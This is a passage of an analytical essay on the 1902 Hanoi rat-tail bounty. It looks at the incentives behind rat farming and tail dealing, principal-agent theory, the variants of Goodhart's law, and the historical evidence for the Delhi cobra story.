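*Culling of Urban Norway Rats and Carriage of Bartonella spp. Bacteria*, another Vancouver study, found the opposite for *Bartonella*, a group of bacteria that fleas spread. Infection became more common except on the blocks where researchers had killed rats. Plague also spreads through fleas, so this may be the closer comparison, but neither study establishes what a cull in Hanoi would have done.

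### What would have measured the target better

Hanoi could have chosen fixed sites, say 100 houses, yards and manholes across the city, and set the same number of traps in each for a few nights every month, starting before the bounty. Officials would have paid the trappers a wage that did not depend on the catch. With effort held constant, a change in the catch would have been some evidence of a change in the number of rats. Leaving one district out of the bounty for a while would have helped separate the bounty's effect from that of the seasons.

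Researchers usually express trapping results as rats caught per 100 trap-nights, where one trap-night is one trap set for one night. *A Two-Year Ecological Study of Norway Rats*, for example, reports 802 rats from 7,653 trap-nights in Salvador, or about 10.5 per 100. Unlike Hanoi's totals, this rate does not rise simply because more people hunt rats.

Pertile, Lustosa and colleagues used this method to check a poisoning campaign in Salvador (*Evaluation of the impact of chemical control on the ecology of Rattus*, 2022). They trapped at the same 40 points before the campaign and again three and six months after it. They caught 13.9 rats per 100 trap-nights before, then 15.1, then 11.1, differences small enough to be chance. The city agency that put down the poison had inspected houses for signs of rats, such as droppings and burrows, and found that the share of houses with such signs fell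 from 39 to 21 per cent. Both results may be right, because the agency made its final inspection only 15 days after the last round of poison. The rats may have declined and then recovered before the researchers returned.

Fixed traps also have faults. Ordinary snap traps are too weak to hold large rats, and Rahelinirina and colleagues found signs that mice were filling the traps before rats could reach them. Adding a second method, such as tracking plates or the London wheat census, is safer, but the methods can disagree. Awoniyi and colleagues worked in the same neighbourhood as Pertile and colleagues at about the same time, and their plates showed a large fall in activity that the traps did not. A plate cannot distinguish one active rat from several, and the two teams sampled different sites.

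To track plague itself, officials would have needed to know how many rats were infected and how many people fell ill. The Paris laboratory trapped rats occasionally and dissected every one to check for plague. Between 1922 and 1927, it found 120 infected rats in and around the city, and doctors confirmed 27 human cases there. Paris learned more about its plague risk from a few thousand systematically trapped rats a year than Hanoi did from hundreds of thousands.

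## Why people cut tails instead of killing rats

A rat's tail earned one cent whether the rat was dead or alive, so killing the rat added work but no money. This explains why some people left rats alive, but not why anyone would breed them or have them brought from the far side of Tonkin, which took much more work than killing one.

### Three ways to sell a tail

The bounty could work only if every tail came from a dead rat and every death reduced the number of living rats in Hanoi. When people cut off a tail and let the rat go, they did not meet the first condition.

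Once people farmed rats, the number killed no longer showed whether the rat population was falling. Killing farmed rats did not help Hanoi, because people had bred them only for the bounty. A farmer could kill every rat before handing in its tail, so better proof of death would not have exposed the fraud.

Dealers who sent in tails from elsewhere broke the same connection, since any rats that died had not been living in Hanoi.

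Every row in this table earned someone one cent and added one to the official count:

| What happened to the rat | Immediate effect on Hanoi's living rats |
|---|---|
| A hunter caught it in the city and killed it | One fewer |
| A hunter caught it in the city, cut off its tail and released it | No change, then more if it bred |
| A farmer bred it outside the city and killed it | No change |
| A farmer bred it and it escaped into the city | One more |
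| Someone elsewhere in Tonkin killed it and a dealer sent the tail | No change |
| A dealer brought it in alive and it escaped | One more |

In his 2019 essay, Vann wrote that the city at first paid for whole dead rats and switched to tails only after hundreds of carcasses arrived at city hall. Under the original rule, nobody could have collected the bounty and still released the rat. Rat farmers and dealers could have made money under either rule, although tails were much easier to carry.

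### What a hunter gained by letting a rat go

Suppose a hunter has caught a live rat and cut off its tail. The rat has no second tail to sell, so it can earn the hunter more money only through its young. Releasing it pays better than killing it if:

n × q × (1 − c) + k > 0

- n is the number of extra young that the released rat adds while the bounty lasts.
- q is the share of those young that the same hunter later catches.
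- c is the cost, in cents, of catching one of them.
- k is the trouble of killing the rat and getting rid of the body, also in cents. It is negative if a dead rat is easier to deal with than a live one.

For most hunters the first part of this sum was tiny. Saigoneer estimates that a pair of rats produces 35 to 70 young a year, or about 9 to 18 in three months. A hunter who caught one in every 20,000 of the city's rats each day would have less than half a per cent chance of catching any particular rat over 90 days. Releasing a female would therefore earn that hunter less than a tenth of a cent, even if all her young survived and cost nothing to catch. Releasing a male would earn almost nothing, because other males would have mated with the same females if he had been killed.

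The decision then depended on whether killing a rat was more trouble than releasing it. A hunter who had caught a rat alive in a basket might well have preferred to drop it back down the drain than to kill and bury it. But live rats bite, so cutting the tail off a dead one was much safer. Hunters whose traps killed the rats had no decision to make. For a lone hunter in a big city, releasing rats may not have been worth the bother.

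Releasing rats made more sense where the same people would later catch the young. A family trapping in its own isolated granary might recapture half of a female's young, which would be worth roughly 4 to 9 cents over three months, less the cost of catching them. A village could also agree to spare its rats. This would be easier to keep to than an agreement among fishermen to throw back fish, because a fisherman loses the price of each fish he releases, while a rat hunter could still collect the bounty on the tail.

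Some of the tailless rats that alarmed the officials may have come from farms. Vann told Franceschini that people farmed rats, cut off their tails and then let them go to breed. In the 2019 essay, the tailless rat of July turned up in the suburbs, where investigators also found the farms. A farm's breeding animals would have had no tails, because the farmer could sell the tails and keep the animals. A few escapes would have been enough to produce the sightings.

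### What a farmer gained

A farmer owned all the young, so q was 1. At one cent a tail, a pair of rats that produced 35 to 70 young a year would earn 35 to 70 cents a year before costs. The yearly profit from a pair is:

n × (1 − c) − F

Farming pays if the total cost per tail, including the parents' keep, is under one cent. This means c must be less than 1 − F/n, where c is the cost in cents of raising one young rat and delivering its tail, F is the cost in cents of keeping the parents for a year, and n is the number of young that survive long enough to lose their tails. If the parents cost 14 cents a year to keep, a farmer profits by spending less than 0.6 cents on each young rat with 35 per pair, or less than 0.8 cents with 70.

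No record of the farmers' costs has been found, but they would have been low for several reasons. Farmers could feed the rats scraps. The city apparently paid the same for small and large tails, so farmers did not need to raise rats to full size. One person could also carry hundreds of tails into Hanoi in a single trip.

Paying for tails also spared rat farmers a choice livestock owners normally face, between selling an animal and keeping it for breeding. If the city had insisted on whole rats, each one sold would have left the farmer with one fewer to breed. Under the tail bounty, a farmer with 20 young rats could sell all 20 tails and still breed from all 20 rats. A farm could therefore earn money from every animal while growing as fast as the rats could breed.

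The bounty ended quickly, which limited the profits from breeding rats. A pair bought on the first day would have produced only about 9 to 18 young in three months, and the farmer had to pay for cages out of the money from their tails. But nobody knew that the bounty would end so soon. Vann also told Franceschini that the payment was "a few cents" a tail, though most of his accounts say one cent. At three cents, a farmer could have spent three times as much on each tail and still broken even.

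If hunting had reduced the number of rats, farming them would have become more attractive. A hunter who caught one in every 20,000 rats each day would catch five a day in a city of 100,000 rats, but only one a day once 20,000 were left. A farmer's rats would be no harder to find than before. If officials had then doubled the payment to keep the hunters working, they would also have doubled the most a farmer could spend on each rat without losing money.

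Few people needed to think of breeding rats themselves. Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Freakonomics that he probably wouldn't have been clever enough to start, but hoped he would have copied a neighbour who did. He would have bought one male and four or five females. At the breeding rate Saigoneer gives, five females could have produced 175 to 350 young in a year, worth 1.75 to 3.5 piastres before costs.

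### What a dealer gained

Only Hanoi paid for rat tails, at a cent each. A dealer could profit by buying tails in the countryside and carrying them to the city, as long as the tails and the journey together cost less than the bounty. Dealers did not have to wait for rats to breed, and they could draw on the rats of a whole region.

Tails would have been easier to transport than live rats, which bite, fight and die on the way. Tails also weigh little and need no food. Dealers had reason to bring in live rats only if someone in Hanoi wanted them, and the most likely buyers were rat farmers starting or expanding their stock. Vann's accounts mention trade in both, but most of it was probably in tails.

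The trade in tails may have done some good in the villages, if people there killed rats that would otherwise have eaten their rice. Farming rats gave people the strongest reason to keep them alive, because the farmer collected the bounty on each of the young. Importing tails was the quickest way to get a large number of them.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a general model of what happens when an employer pays for one part of a job and cannot observe another. The worker, or agent, divides effort among several tasks. The employer, or principal, sees only imperfect measures of some of them and pays a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit measured. In Hanoi the fixed sum was zero and the amount per unit was one cent.

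In the usual model with a single task, higher pay makes the agent work harder but also exposes them to more risk. With several tasks, pay also affects how the agent divides their attention among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents of such plans feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills the tests measured and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers may also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

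An ordinary rat-catcher can also earn more by releasing rats than by killing them. Suppose that catching a live rat and cutting off its tail takes 100 minutes, and that killing it and burying the body takes another 20. In a ten-hour day, a hunter who releases the rats can deliver six tails, and one who kills them can deliver five. Killing the rats therefore costs the hunter one cent a day at a bounty of one cent per tail, and would cost four cents a day if the city raised the bounty to four cents. The higher bounty would bring out more hunters, but it would also give each of them a stronger reason to release the rats.

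Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the best rate of pay when one task is measurable and the other is not. For an agent who does not mind risk and would do at least a little of both tasks, their formula comes down to:

best rate of pay = B₁ − s × B₂

- B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task.
- B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task.
- s is how much effort the agent takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra unit of effort on the measured one.

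In Hanoi, the city measured tail-cutting but not rat-killing. A severed tail was worth nothing to the city in itself, so B₁ was zero. If every extra tail came with an extra death, s was −1, and the best payment for a tail was the full value of a dead rat. Officials assumed that tails and deaths rose together in this way, and they were right about hunters who killed a rat before cutting off its tail. For hunters who saved time by not killing, s was positive and the formula gives a rate below zero, so the city would have done better to pay nothing for tails.

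Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also covers agents who manipulate the measure itself, as managers do when they adjust their accounts and as Hanoi's rat farmers did. If the manipulation uses up resources, the principal should weigh that waste against the real work that the pay encourages. On this view, the discovery of a few farms did not by itself show that Hanoi should pay nothing. The city needed to know what share of the bounty money paid for dead wild rats, and it could not learn this from the tails.

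The model also shows why ownership matters. People who own an asset look after it, so a franchise holder takes more care of a restaurant's long-term value than a manager paid only by monthly sales. Hanoi's rat farmers owned their rats and presumably looked after them well, which worked against the bounty's purpose of reducing the rat population.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result is that a fixed wage can be better than any payment by results. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care and courtesy. If the homeowner pays for punctuality, the builder puts all their effort into finishing on time, which ruins the job if work done without any care is worthless. A builder on a fixed wage has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

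The advice to pay a fixed wage is hard to apply in Hanoi. It assumes that people will do some work without extra pay for it, and few people would hunt rats in a sewer on those terms. According to Vann's 2019 essay, the city first tried to force its own skilled employees to hunt the rats, and they quickly refused. A fixed wage would have removed the reason to cheat, but someone would still have had to make sure the hunters did the work.

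### A badly designed payment

Most economists who tell the Hanoi story treat it as an error in the design of the payment. Their explanation doesn't depend on anything particular to the Vietnamese or the French. People supply what a buyer pays for in whatever way costs them least, and Hanoi paid for tails. Anyone who had worked through the costs could have predicted rat farms where land and scraps were cheap and officials seldom came, and tail dealers wherever a tail cost less than a cent.

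On Freakonomics, Levitt advised governments that offer rewards to accept that some of the people who respond will be cleverer than their officials, and to try to imagine how those people might cheat. He also advised keeping the rules simple, because complicated rules give people more to exploit. The Hanoi bounty doesn't fit this second piece of advice well, since few rules could be simpler than a cent for a tail. That simplicity made the bounty easy for the city to run, but it also made it just as easy for everyone else to work out how to profit.

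This explanation accounts well for what people did, but less well for why the officials failed to foresee it or took three months to find out.

### Outwitting the colonial state

Vann told Saigoneer that the episode showed "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful", and he described the fraud to Gilbert as resistance to colonialism.

There is a good case for this view. The French were offering the Vietnamese a cent a rat to clear up a problem that had grown in sewers built mainly for French houses. The government did not answer to the Vietnamese, and people under such a government have few safe ways to oppose it. Cheating on the bounty cost the state money and was much less dangerous than a riot.

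The rat farms are weak evidence of political opposition because nobody recorded the farmers' motives. Villagers would have bred rats the same way whether they hated the French or wanted a few more cents. Vann himself has described the farms both as opposition and as a way to make money. On Freakonomics he joked that they showed the Vietnamese acquiring the entrepreneurial spirit that the French had hoped to teach them. The strike of July 1902 is also ambiguous, because the workers were asking for higher pay. The demonstrations against house-burning and the seizure of bodies are much better evidence, since people took part at some risk and with no prospect of payment.

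Vann therefore argues convincingly that the fraud embarrassed the colonial state, but does not prove that the farmers intended it to.

### Would shared aims have prevented the harm?

According to Vann, the Vietnamese did not share the government's aims. The tail payment would certainly have done little harm among people who shared those aims completely, but Hanoi would not have needed a bounty for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the agent and the principal want exactly the same thing, the best result needs no payment by results.

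Vietnamese residents probably wanted fewer rats and less plague, but they also wanted money. They had at least as much to fear from plague as the French did, and they made up most of the recorded victims in 1903. They had less reason to care about French drains or the colonial budget.

People who wanted fewer rats might have killed the ones they caught instead of releasing them. They usually gained so little from releasing a rat that a mild sense of duty would have outweighed it, but self-interest would not have. If one fewer rat was worth two cents in total to a city of 100,000 people, each person's share of the benefit was 0.00002 cents. Residents had a strong personal reason to kill the rats in their own kitchens but very little reason to kill one they had caught in the street.

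Wanting Hanoi rid of rats would not have stopped the rat farmers. A farmer who kept rats caged outside the city and killed them all added none to its streets, and could still hope for the plague to end. Farmers like this, and dealers in tails, would have given up the business only if they cared whether the government's money was well spent. Shared concern about rats would have prevented some escapes and releases, but officials would still have paid for useless tails and believed a false count.

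The people who cheated were not necessarily residents of Hanoi. The rat farmers lived outside the city limits, and the dealers' suppliers lived all over Tonkin. A small number of farmers and dealers could have turned in far more tails than the honest hunters. If 1,000 residents each killed one rat a day and turned in its tail, and ten dealers each turned in 500 tails a day, the dealers would have supplied more than four-fifths of the total.

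A pig bounty at Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, is a rough test because the hunters had no quarrel with the army like the one the Vietnamese had with the French. Wild pigs were digging up the grounds and damaging expensive training equipment, so from 2007 the post paid hunters $40 for each tail. One of the best-known hunters was a retired master sergeant who considered the pigs a nuisance and shot them for recreation anyway.

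People still looked for other sources of tails. A local meat processor told Freakonomics that callers had asked him to save tails for them, and that some people wanted to take them from domestic pigs or even unborn piglets. A taxidermist said people had tried to buy tails from a friend's pig farm. He put the price of a piglet at $5 or $10, which would leave a profit of at least $30 per tail. These stories are second-hand, and the post's wildlife staff had no record of any fraud. Most people there thought cheating was not widespread. The meat processor said he had refused to take part because it was wrong. Shared aims and ordinary honesty may have kept the fraud small, even though some people were tempted.

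If residents had wanted the bounty to succeed, they would probably have helped Hanoi most by exposing the fraud sooner. A rat farm is hard to hide from neighbours, who might have reported one within days. Instead, the authorities learned of the first farm only when a health official inspected the village.

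## Perverse incentives, Goodhart's law and the cobra effect

People who retell the Hanoi story call it a perverse incentive, a case of Goodhart's law or a cobra effect, often all three at once. These terms come from different fields and mean different things. The first two fit Hanoi reasonably well, because people sold tails from rats they had not killed. "Cobra effect", in its original sense, fits only if the bounty left the city with more rats than it would otherwise have had, and nobody has shown that it did.

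### Two ways for a scheme to fail

A proxy can stop tracking the target, so that a rise in the proxy no longer indicates progress. The target can also end up worse than it would have been without the scheme. Hanoi's bounty plainly failed in the first way. It may also have failed in the second, but no known count of live rats can settle that.

Suppose the city pays for 1,000 tails: 600 from rats that hunters killed in Hanoi, 200 from rats that hunters released, and 200 from farmed rats, 50 of which escape into the city. Although 400 of the tails don't come from rats killed in Hanoi, the city has 550 fewer rats, ignoring later breeding. If only 100 of the 1,000 tails came from rats killed in Hanoi and 150 farmed rats escaped, the clerks would count the same number of tails, but the city would have 50 more rats than before.

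A bounty's effect should be measured against what would have happened without it, rather than against the number of rats on the day it began. Rats can multiply during a bounty that is helping, if they would have multiplied faster without it. At Fort Benning, a US Army post that paid for pigs' tails, a researcher found that the pig population had grown while hunters were handing in tails. But according to Freakonomics, a drought was ending at the time, so the pigs had more to eat anyway. The post had also given hunters free cafeteria waste to use as bait, which fed the pigs they failed to shoot, so the scheme itself caused part of the growth even without cheating.

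### Where the names come from

In 1975 the American management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, which describes organisations that reward behaviour they want to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. Universities, for instance, hoped for good teaching but promoted people for research. Hanoi's bounty fits this description closely. The city wanted fewer rats but paid for tails, so it ended up paying people to breed rats.

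Kerr called this a folly, but Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argued that it can be sensible, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals and may reward one while still hoping for the other. Hanoi's officials asked for tails because they had a second goal, keeping thousands of carcasses away from city hall. But this defence works best for people who know what they are giving up, and the officials did not think they were giving up anything, because they assumed that every tail meant a dead rat.

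Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks were adopting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the chosen measures had broken down the most. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his paper in its bibliography as the first to mention the law. Goodhart later called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, in an account that a banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

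Strictly, Goodhart's statement does not fit Hanoi, because it is about observed regularities, and the city had no figures showing that rats became scarcer as people cut off more tails. Officials assumed from common sense that a tail meant a dead rat, since people do not normally cut the tails off live ones.

Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the inspection of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin, whose 1996 essay on accountability Strathern cited. "Target" here means a figure that people try to hit, so in Hanoi it would be the number of tails, not the outcome the city wanted.

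Strathern's wording suits Hanoi better than Goodhart's, although nobody seems to have used tails as a measure before the city began paying for them. In 1901, an inspector who found severed tails in the street could have used them to estimate roughly how many rats people were killing, but by July 1902 that estimate would have been unreliable.

Goodhart also argued that officials who set a target may tolerate manipulation so that they can claim to have met it, a point that retellings usually omit. This might help to explain why the French took three months to discover the fraud, although there is no evidence that anyone noticed the cheating and kept quiet.

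*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes in full a broader claim that the American psychologist Donald Campbell made in the mid-1970s. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors for a school programme in Texarkana were to earn more if pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the pupils the answers.

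Another of Campbell's examples is even more like the tail bounty. During the Vietnam War, the US military adopted the "body count", a tally of enemy dead left on the battlefield, because earlier estimates of enemy losses were unbelievably high and nobody could check them. Commanders then came under pressure to have bodies to count, whether or not this helped to win the war. Hanoi's officials also chose a physical proof of death because it was easy to verify, and they too created a demand for the proof itself. The bounty fits both parts of Campbell's law, because people corrupted the count of tails and some of them stopped killing the rats they caught.

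Economists use the term "perverse incentive", which has no single inventor, for a reward that works against its own purpose. The Hanoi bounty became one when the first villager bred rats for their tails, and it would have been one even if hunters had killed a hundred wild rats for every farmed rat.

The German economist Horst Siebert introduced the term "cobra effect" in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. According to *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024), he used it for solutions that make problems worse. To call the Hanoi bounty a cobra effect in this sense, a historian would need evidence that it increased the number of rats or the amount of plague, not just evidence of cheating.

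### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for cases in which efforts to improve a proxy destroy its statistical relationship with the goal. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. One of Hanoi's problems fits none of these, because in one respect there was no relationship to destroy. Even an honest count of tails would have measured how many rats had been killed, not how many were still alive.

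Regressional failure comes from noise. If a measure equals the true value plus a random error, the highest scores will tend to belong to cases where the error was large and positive. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will not be the best players. The remedy is to expect less of high scores than they seem to promise. If the true values and the errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is:

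estimate = average + (recorded value − average) × V / (V + E)

- V is the variance of the true values, a measure of how widely they spread.
- E is the variance of the errors.

The formula applies to the record of 20,114 rats on 12 June because the highest of about a hundred daily totals probably comes from a day when the clerks counted too many. Suppose, using invented figures, that the true number of rats killed averaged 8,000 a day, with a standard deviation of 4,000, and that the clerks' errors had a standard deviation of 2,000. V / (V + E) is then 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8, and a recorded total of 20,000 suggests a true total of about 17,600. This is a reason to distrust the record a little, but it doesn't explain why the bounty failed, because random counting errors don't lead people to breed rats.

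Extremal failure happens when the proxy reaches levels at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so anyone using them to predict storm damage would underestimate it in the worst storms. High totals may have encouraged the fraud in Hanoi in a similar way. Hunters could easily find a few hundred rats a day in the city, but at several thousand a day local rats might have become harder to catch, and people would have turned to farms and dealers. The fraud did not depend on high totals, though, because a dealer who could buy a tail cheaply in the countryside made money on the first day, whatever the city's total.

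Causal failure happens when the person in charge, whom Manheim and Garrabrant call the regulator, changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a headteacher who raises pupils' grades by altering the records has not taught them anything. Cutting tails from live rats similarly produced tails without killing rats, but it falls outside this category because Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for the regulator's own actions, and French officials did not cut the tails themselves.

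In adversarial failure, someone else breaks the relationship because their aims differ from the regulator's. They need not be hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the regulator has offered an incentive, and they describe the ordinary kind in two steps. The regulator's payment first adds the proxy to whatever the other person already wanted:

new aim = old aim + proxy

The person then looks for another cause of the proxy that the regulator overlooked or assumed would stay constant, and changes it. Hanoi's officials had presumably never considered rat farming, since it was not profitable until they introduced the bounty.

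The Hanoi fraud therefore best fits the adversarial category. Its mechanism was causal, since people produced tails without reducing the city's rat population, but residents and dealers were responsible, not the regulator. Regressional and extremal effects might also have contributed, but they would probably have done little harm if everyone had been honest.

A drawback of the classification is that it gives familiar names new meanings. A cobra effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense requires only that someone's response to an incentive breaks the link between proxy and goal. Hanoi clearly fits this definition, but only possibly fits Siebert's. Manheim and Garrabrant also associate Campbell's law with people who manipulate a measure without being paid for it, which would exclude Campbell's own example of the Texarkana contractors. They acknowledge that their categories do not match what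 the original writers discussed.

### Bred cobras, country rats and easy catches

A cobra that someone breeds and then kills meets every condition of a simple snake bounty, and the proof of its death is genuine. Paying for it wastes money and leaves the number of wild cobras unchanged. The proxy (dead cobras) therefore increases without any progress toward the target (fewer wild cobras). In the Delhi story, the cobra problem gets worse only when the breeders release the snakes they can no longer sell.

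Producing something in order to destroy it can do harm even if all of it is destroyed. Freakonomics describes a United Nations scheme that gave companies valuable carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common coolant. Companies made more of the coolant to have more HFC-23 to destroy. They destroyed the gas, but the coolant itself harmed the environment. Similarly, a rat farmer who killed every animal could still have done harm if the caged rats had spread plague to the village.

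Rats killed in the countryside are a harder case because the answer depends on which area the bounty was meant to help. If the French wanted fewer rats in Hanoi, killing one in a distant village did not help. If they wanted less plague in Tonkin as a whole, it might have helped almost as much as killing one in the city. Even if the goal was limited to Hanoi, killing a rat just outside the city limits could have helped, since it could easily have moved in. Vann's accounts describe a campaign to clear Hanoi, so it is fair to count the imported tails as a failure of the proxy, although they would have been legitimate under a bounty for all of Tonkin.

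A hunter who kills only the easiest rats to catch is still following the rules, because every rat is wild, local and dead. But these rats may be weak ones that would soon have died anyway, which leaves the city with the healthy, wary animals that breed most. Campbell described a similar problem in employment offices. When managers rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

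Manheim and Garrabrant also have a category for this, the "non-causal cobra effect". The hunter picks the rats that take the least work rather than finding a new way to produce tails, so each tail represents a smaller benefit than the officials expected. The hunter still reduces the number of rats somewhat, which means a bounty can suffer from a Goodhart effect even when nobody lies and there are fewer rats.

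### When a better score means a worse result

Whether chasing a measure is merely useless or actually harmful is partly a mathematical question. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a simple model of it:

M = G + ξ

- G is the true value of an option, such as a research paper or a plan.
- M is the measure of it that people can see.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the two.

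El-Mhamdi and Hoang considered someone who chooses among many options by keeping only those with the highest scores on a measure, M. They asked what happens to the true goal, G, as the choice becomes stricter, say from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent. For most of the analysis, they assumed that the discrepancy between M and G is independent of G, meaning that good options are no more likely to be overrated than bad ones.

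The answer depends mainly on how often the discrepancy is extremely large. Values far from the average almost never occur under a normal distribution, which describes people's heights fairly well. A power law, which is closer to the distribution of great fortunes, occasionally produces a value hundreds of times the usual size.

| True value | Discrepancy | Effect of an ever stricter choice |
|---|---|---|
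| Bounded | Exponential | The true value rises, then levels off |
| Normal | Normal | The true value keeps rising, but its correlation with the measure slowly fades |
| Bounded | Power law | The true value rises, then falls back |
| Power law | Power law with fewer extremes than the true value | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with many more extremes than the true value | The measure and the true value become negatively correlated |

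El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak Goodhart's law when pushing the measure further does no good, and a strong one when it does harm. The strong version can look paradoxical, since a high score ought to be at least slightly good news. Suppose that true values lie between 0 and 1 and that someone keeps only options that score at least 10. Every option that passes must have an enormous discrepancy. An option with a true value of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 10, while an option with a true value of 1 needs only 9. Under a power law, the larger the discrepancy has to be, the further it tends to overshoot:

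average score of the options that pass = m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

Here m is the pass mark, g is the true value, and β is lower when extremes are more common. With m = 10 and β = 4, the worthless options that pass score 15 on average, while the best options that pass average 14.5. Among options that pass, a higher score therefore suggests a lower true value.

When the discrepancy between a measure and its goal is prone to extremes, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a measure that has a 0.9 correlation with the goal should not be used to pick fewer than about the top 49 per cent. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14 per cent.

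Even this strong Goodhart's law does not leave people worse off than choosing at random would, as long as the discrepancy is independent of the true value. A better option needs less luck to reach the pass mark, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. In the bounded case, an extremely strict pass mark removes the gains from selection and returns the average true value to what it was before selection.

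Larger losses require the discrepancy to depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the worst options have the most extreme discrepancies, and the average true value of the chosen options falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi gave an example in which bad options tend to have large discrepancies, and the average true value of the chosen options falls from 1, the average among all options, towards zero, the lowest possible value. Surprisingly, it falls faster when extreme discrepancies are less common. They also found a "benign" case, in which the measure and the goal become almost uncorrelated among the top options but the goal keeps improving.

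These results apply to Hanoi in one limited way. Each person who brought in tails can be treated as an option, where the true value is the number of Hanoi rats they killed and the measure is the number of tails they delivered. A person could kill only so many rats in a day, but a dealer could deliver hundreds of tails from the countryside. With ten such dealers among 1,000 honest residents, the top 1 per cent would consist entirely of dealers. Officials who used tail counts to decide which rat-catchers deserved a medal, or whose methods to copy, would have picked the dealers.

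The model cannot be used to determine whether the bounty increased the number of rats. Hanoi paid everyone a cent for each tail rather than selecting the people with the most tails. The bounty also created the discrepancy, rather than acting on one that already existed, since nobody had been smuggling tails when they were worth nothing. Majka and El-Mhamdi state that they considered only settings without malicious or adversarial players, and the rat farmers and dealers would have to count as adversarial.

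### Did anyone breed cobras in Delhi?

Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor at the University of Alberta, told Freakonomics the usual version of the cobra story. A British official thought Delhi had too many cobras and offered a bounty for them. Some residents began farming cobras, and the administration received so many skins that it ended the scheme. The farmers then released their now worthless snakes. Mehrotra said this made the problem worse "by a few orders of magnitude", which would literally mean hundreds or thousands of times as many cobras.

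The Delhi cobra story appears to have no historical source. Le Breton found little evidence for it. The most detailed investigation is the Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, searched newspapers, government records and a natural history journal, mostly from 1868 to 1894. It found snake bounties and repeated rumours of breeding, but no breeding operation or prosecution.

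The rumours came from other parts of India. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province in the south, began paying two annas for each venomous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. The government halved the payment that May and limited it to cobras. A London newspaper mentioned an allegation that people had bred cobras for the reward, but pointed out that the region's extensive scrubland seemed to offer an unlimited supply of wild snakes to catch. In 1876 another British newspaper repeated an insinuation that nine-tenths of the cobras killed in Bengal came from people's back yards. That would have been about 74,000 home-reared cobras in a year.

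In an 1877 resolution, the government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards because it thought this would "put a premium on breeding" snakes. This was a prediction, and the government cited no case of breeding. So colonial officials foresaw this kind of fraud 25 years before the French in Hanoi offered a cent for each rat tail.

Ten years later, the Bombay government asked local naturalists whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. H. M. Phipson of the Bombay Natural History Society replied that this was "highly improbable" and that he had never known cobras to breed in captivity. He thought the rumour came from people in the forest who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and earned a reward. Phipson wanted the government to encourage this. The practice was a mild form of farming, but because the eggs came from wild snakes,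 killing the hatchlings removed some future cobras from the wild.

The society also relies on Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the British government on India, who wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because venomous snakes take so long to grow. This is weaker evidence than the society suggests. Fayrer wanted more bounties, so he had a motive to dismiss an objection to them. His reasoning also conflicts with Phipson's letter, which shows that people could claim rewards for newly hatched snakes, so a breeder would not have had to wait for them to grow up.

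The investigation does not prove that nobody ever bred a cobra for money. Small-scale fraud might have left no trace, and the society's records on breeding come from Madras, Bengal and Bombay. A reward probably did exist in Delhi, which was then part of Punjab, where the society lists a payment of two annas a snake in the 1870s. But the burden of proof lies with those who tell the story, and they have produced no document. The ending, in which breeders release their snakes and make the problem worse, has the least support, because none of the early rumours the society quotes mentions a release.

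### The "rat effect"

Vann told Freakonomics that he was "pushing for the rat effect, in lieu of the cobra effect." He has a good argument, because archival records document the Hanoi hunt and no comparable evidence supports the Delhi story. The evidence for the rat farms is thinner than the evidence for the hunt.

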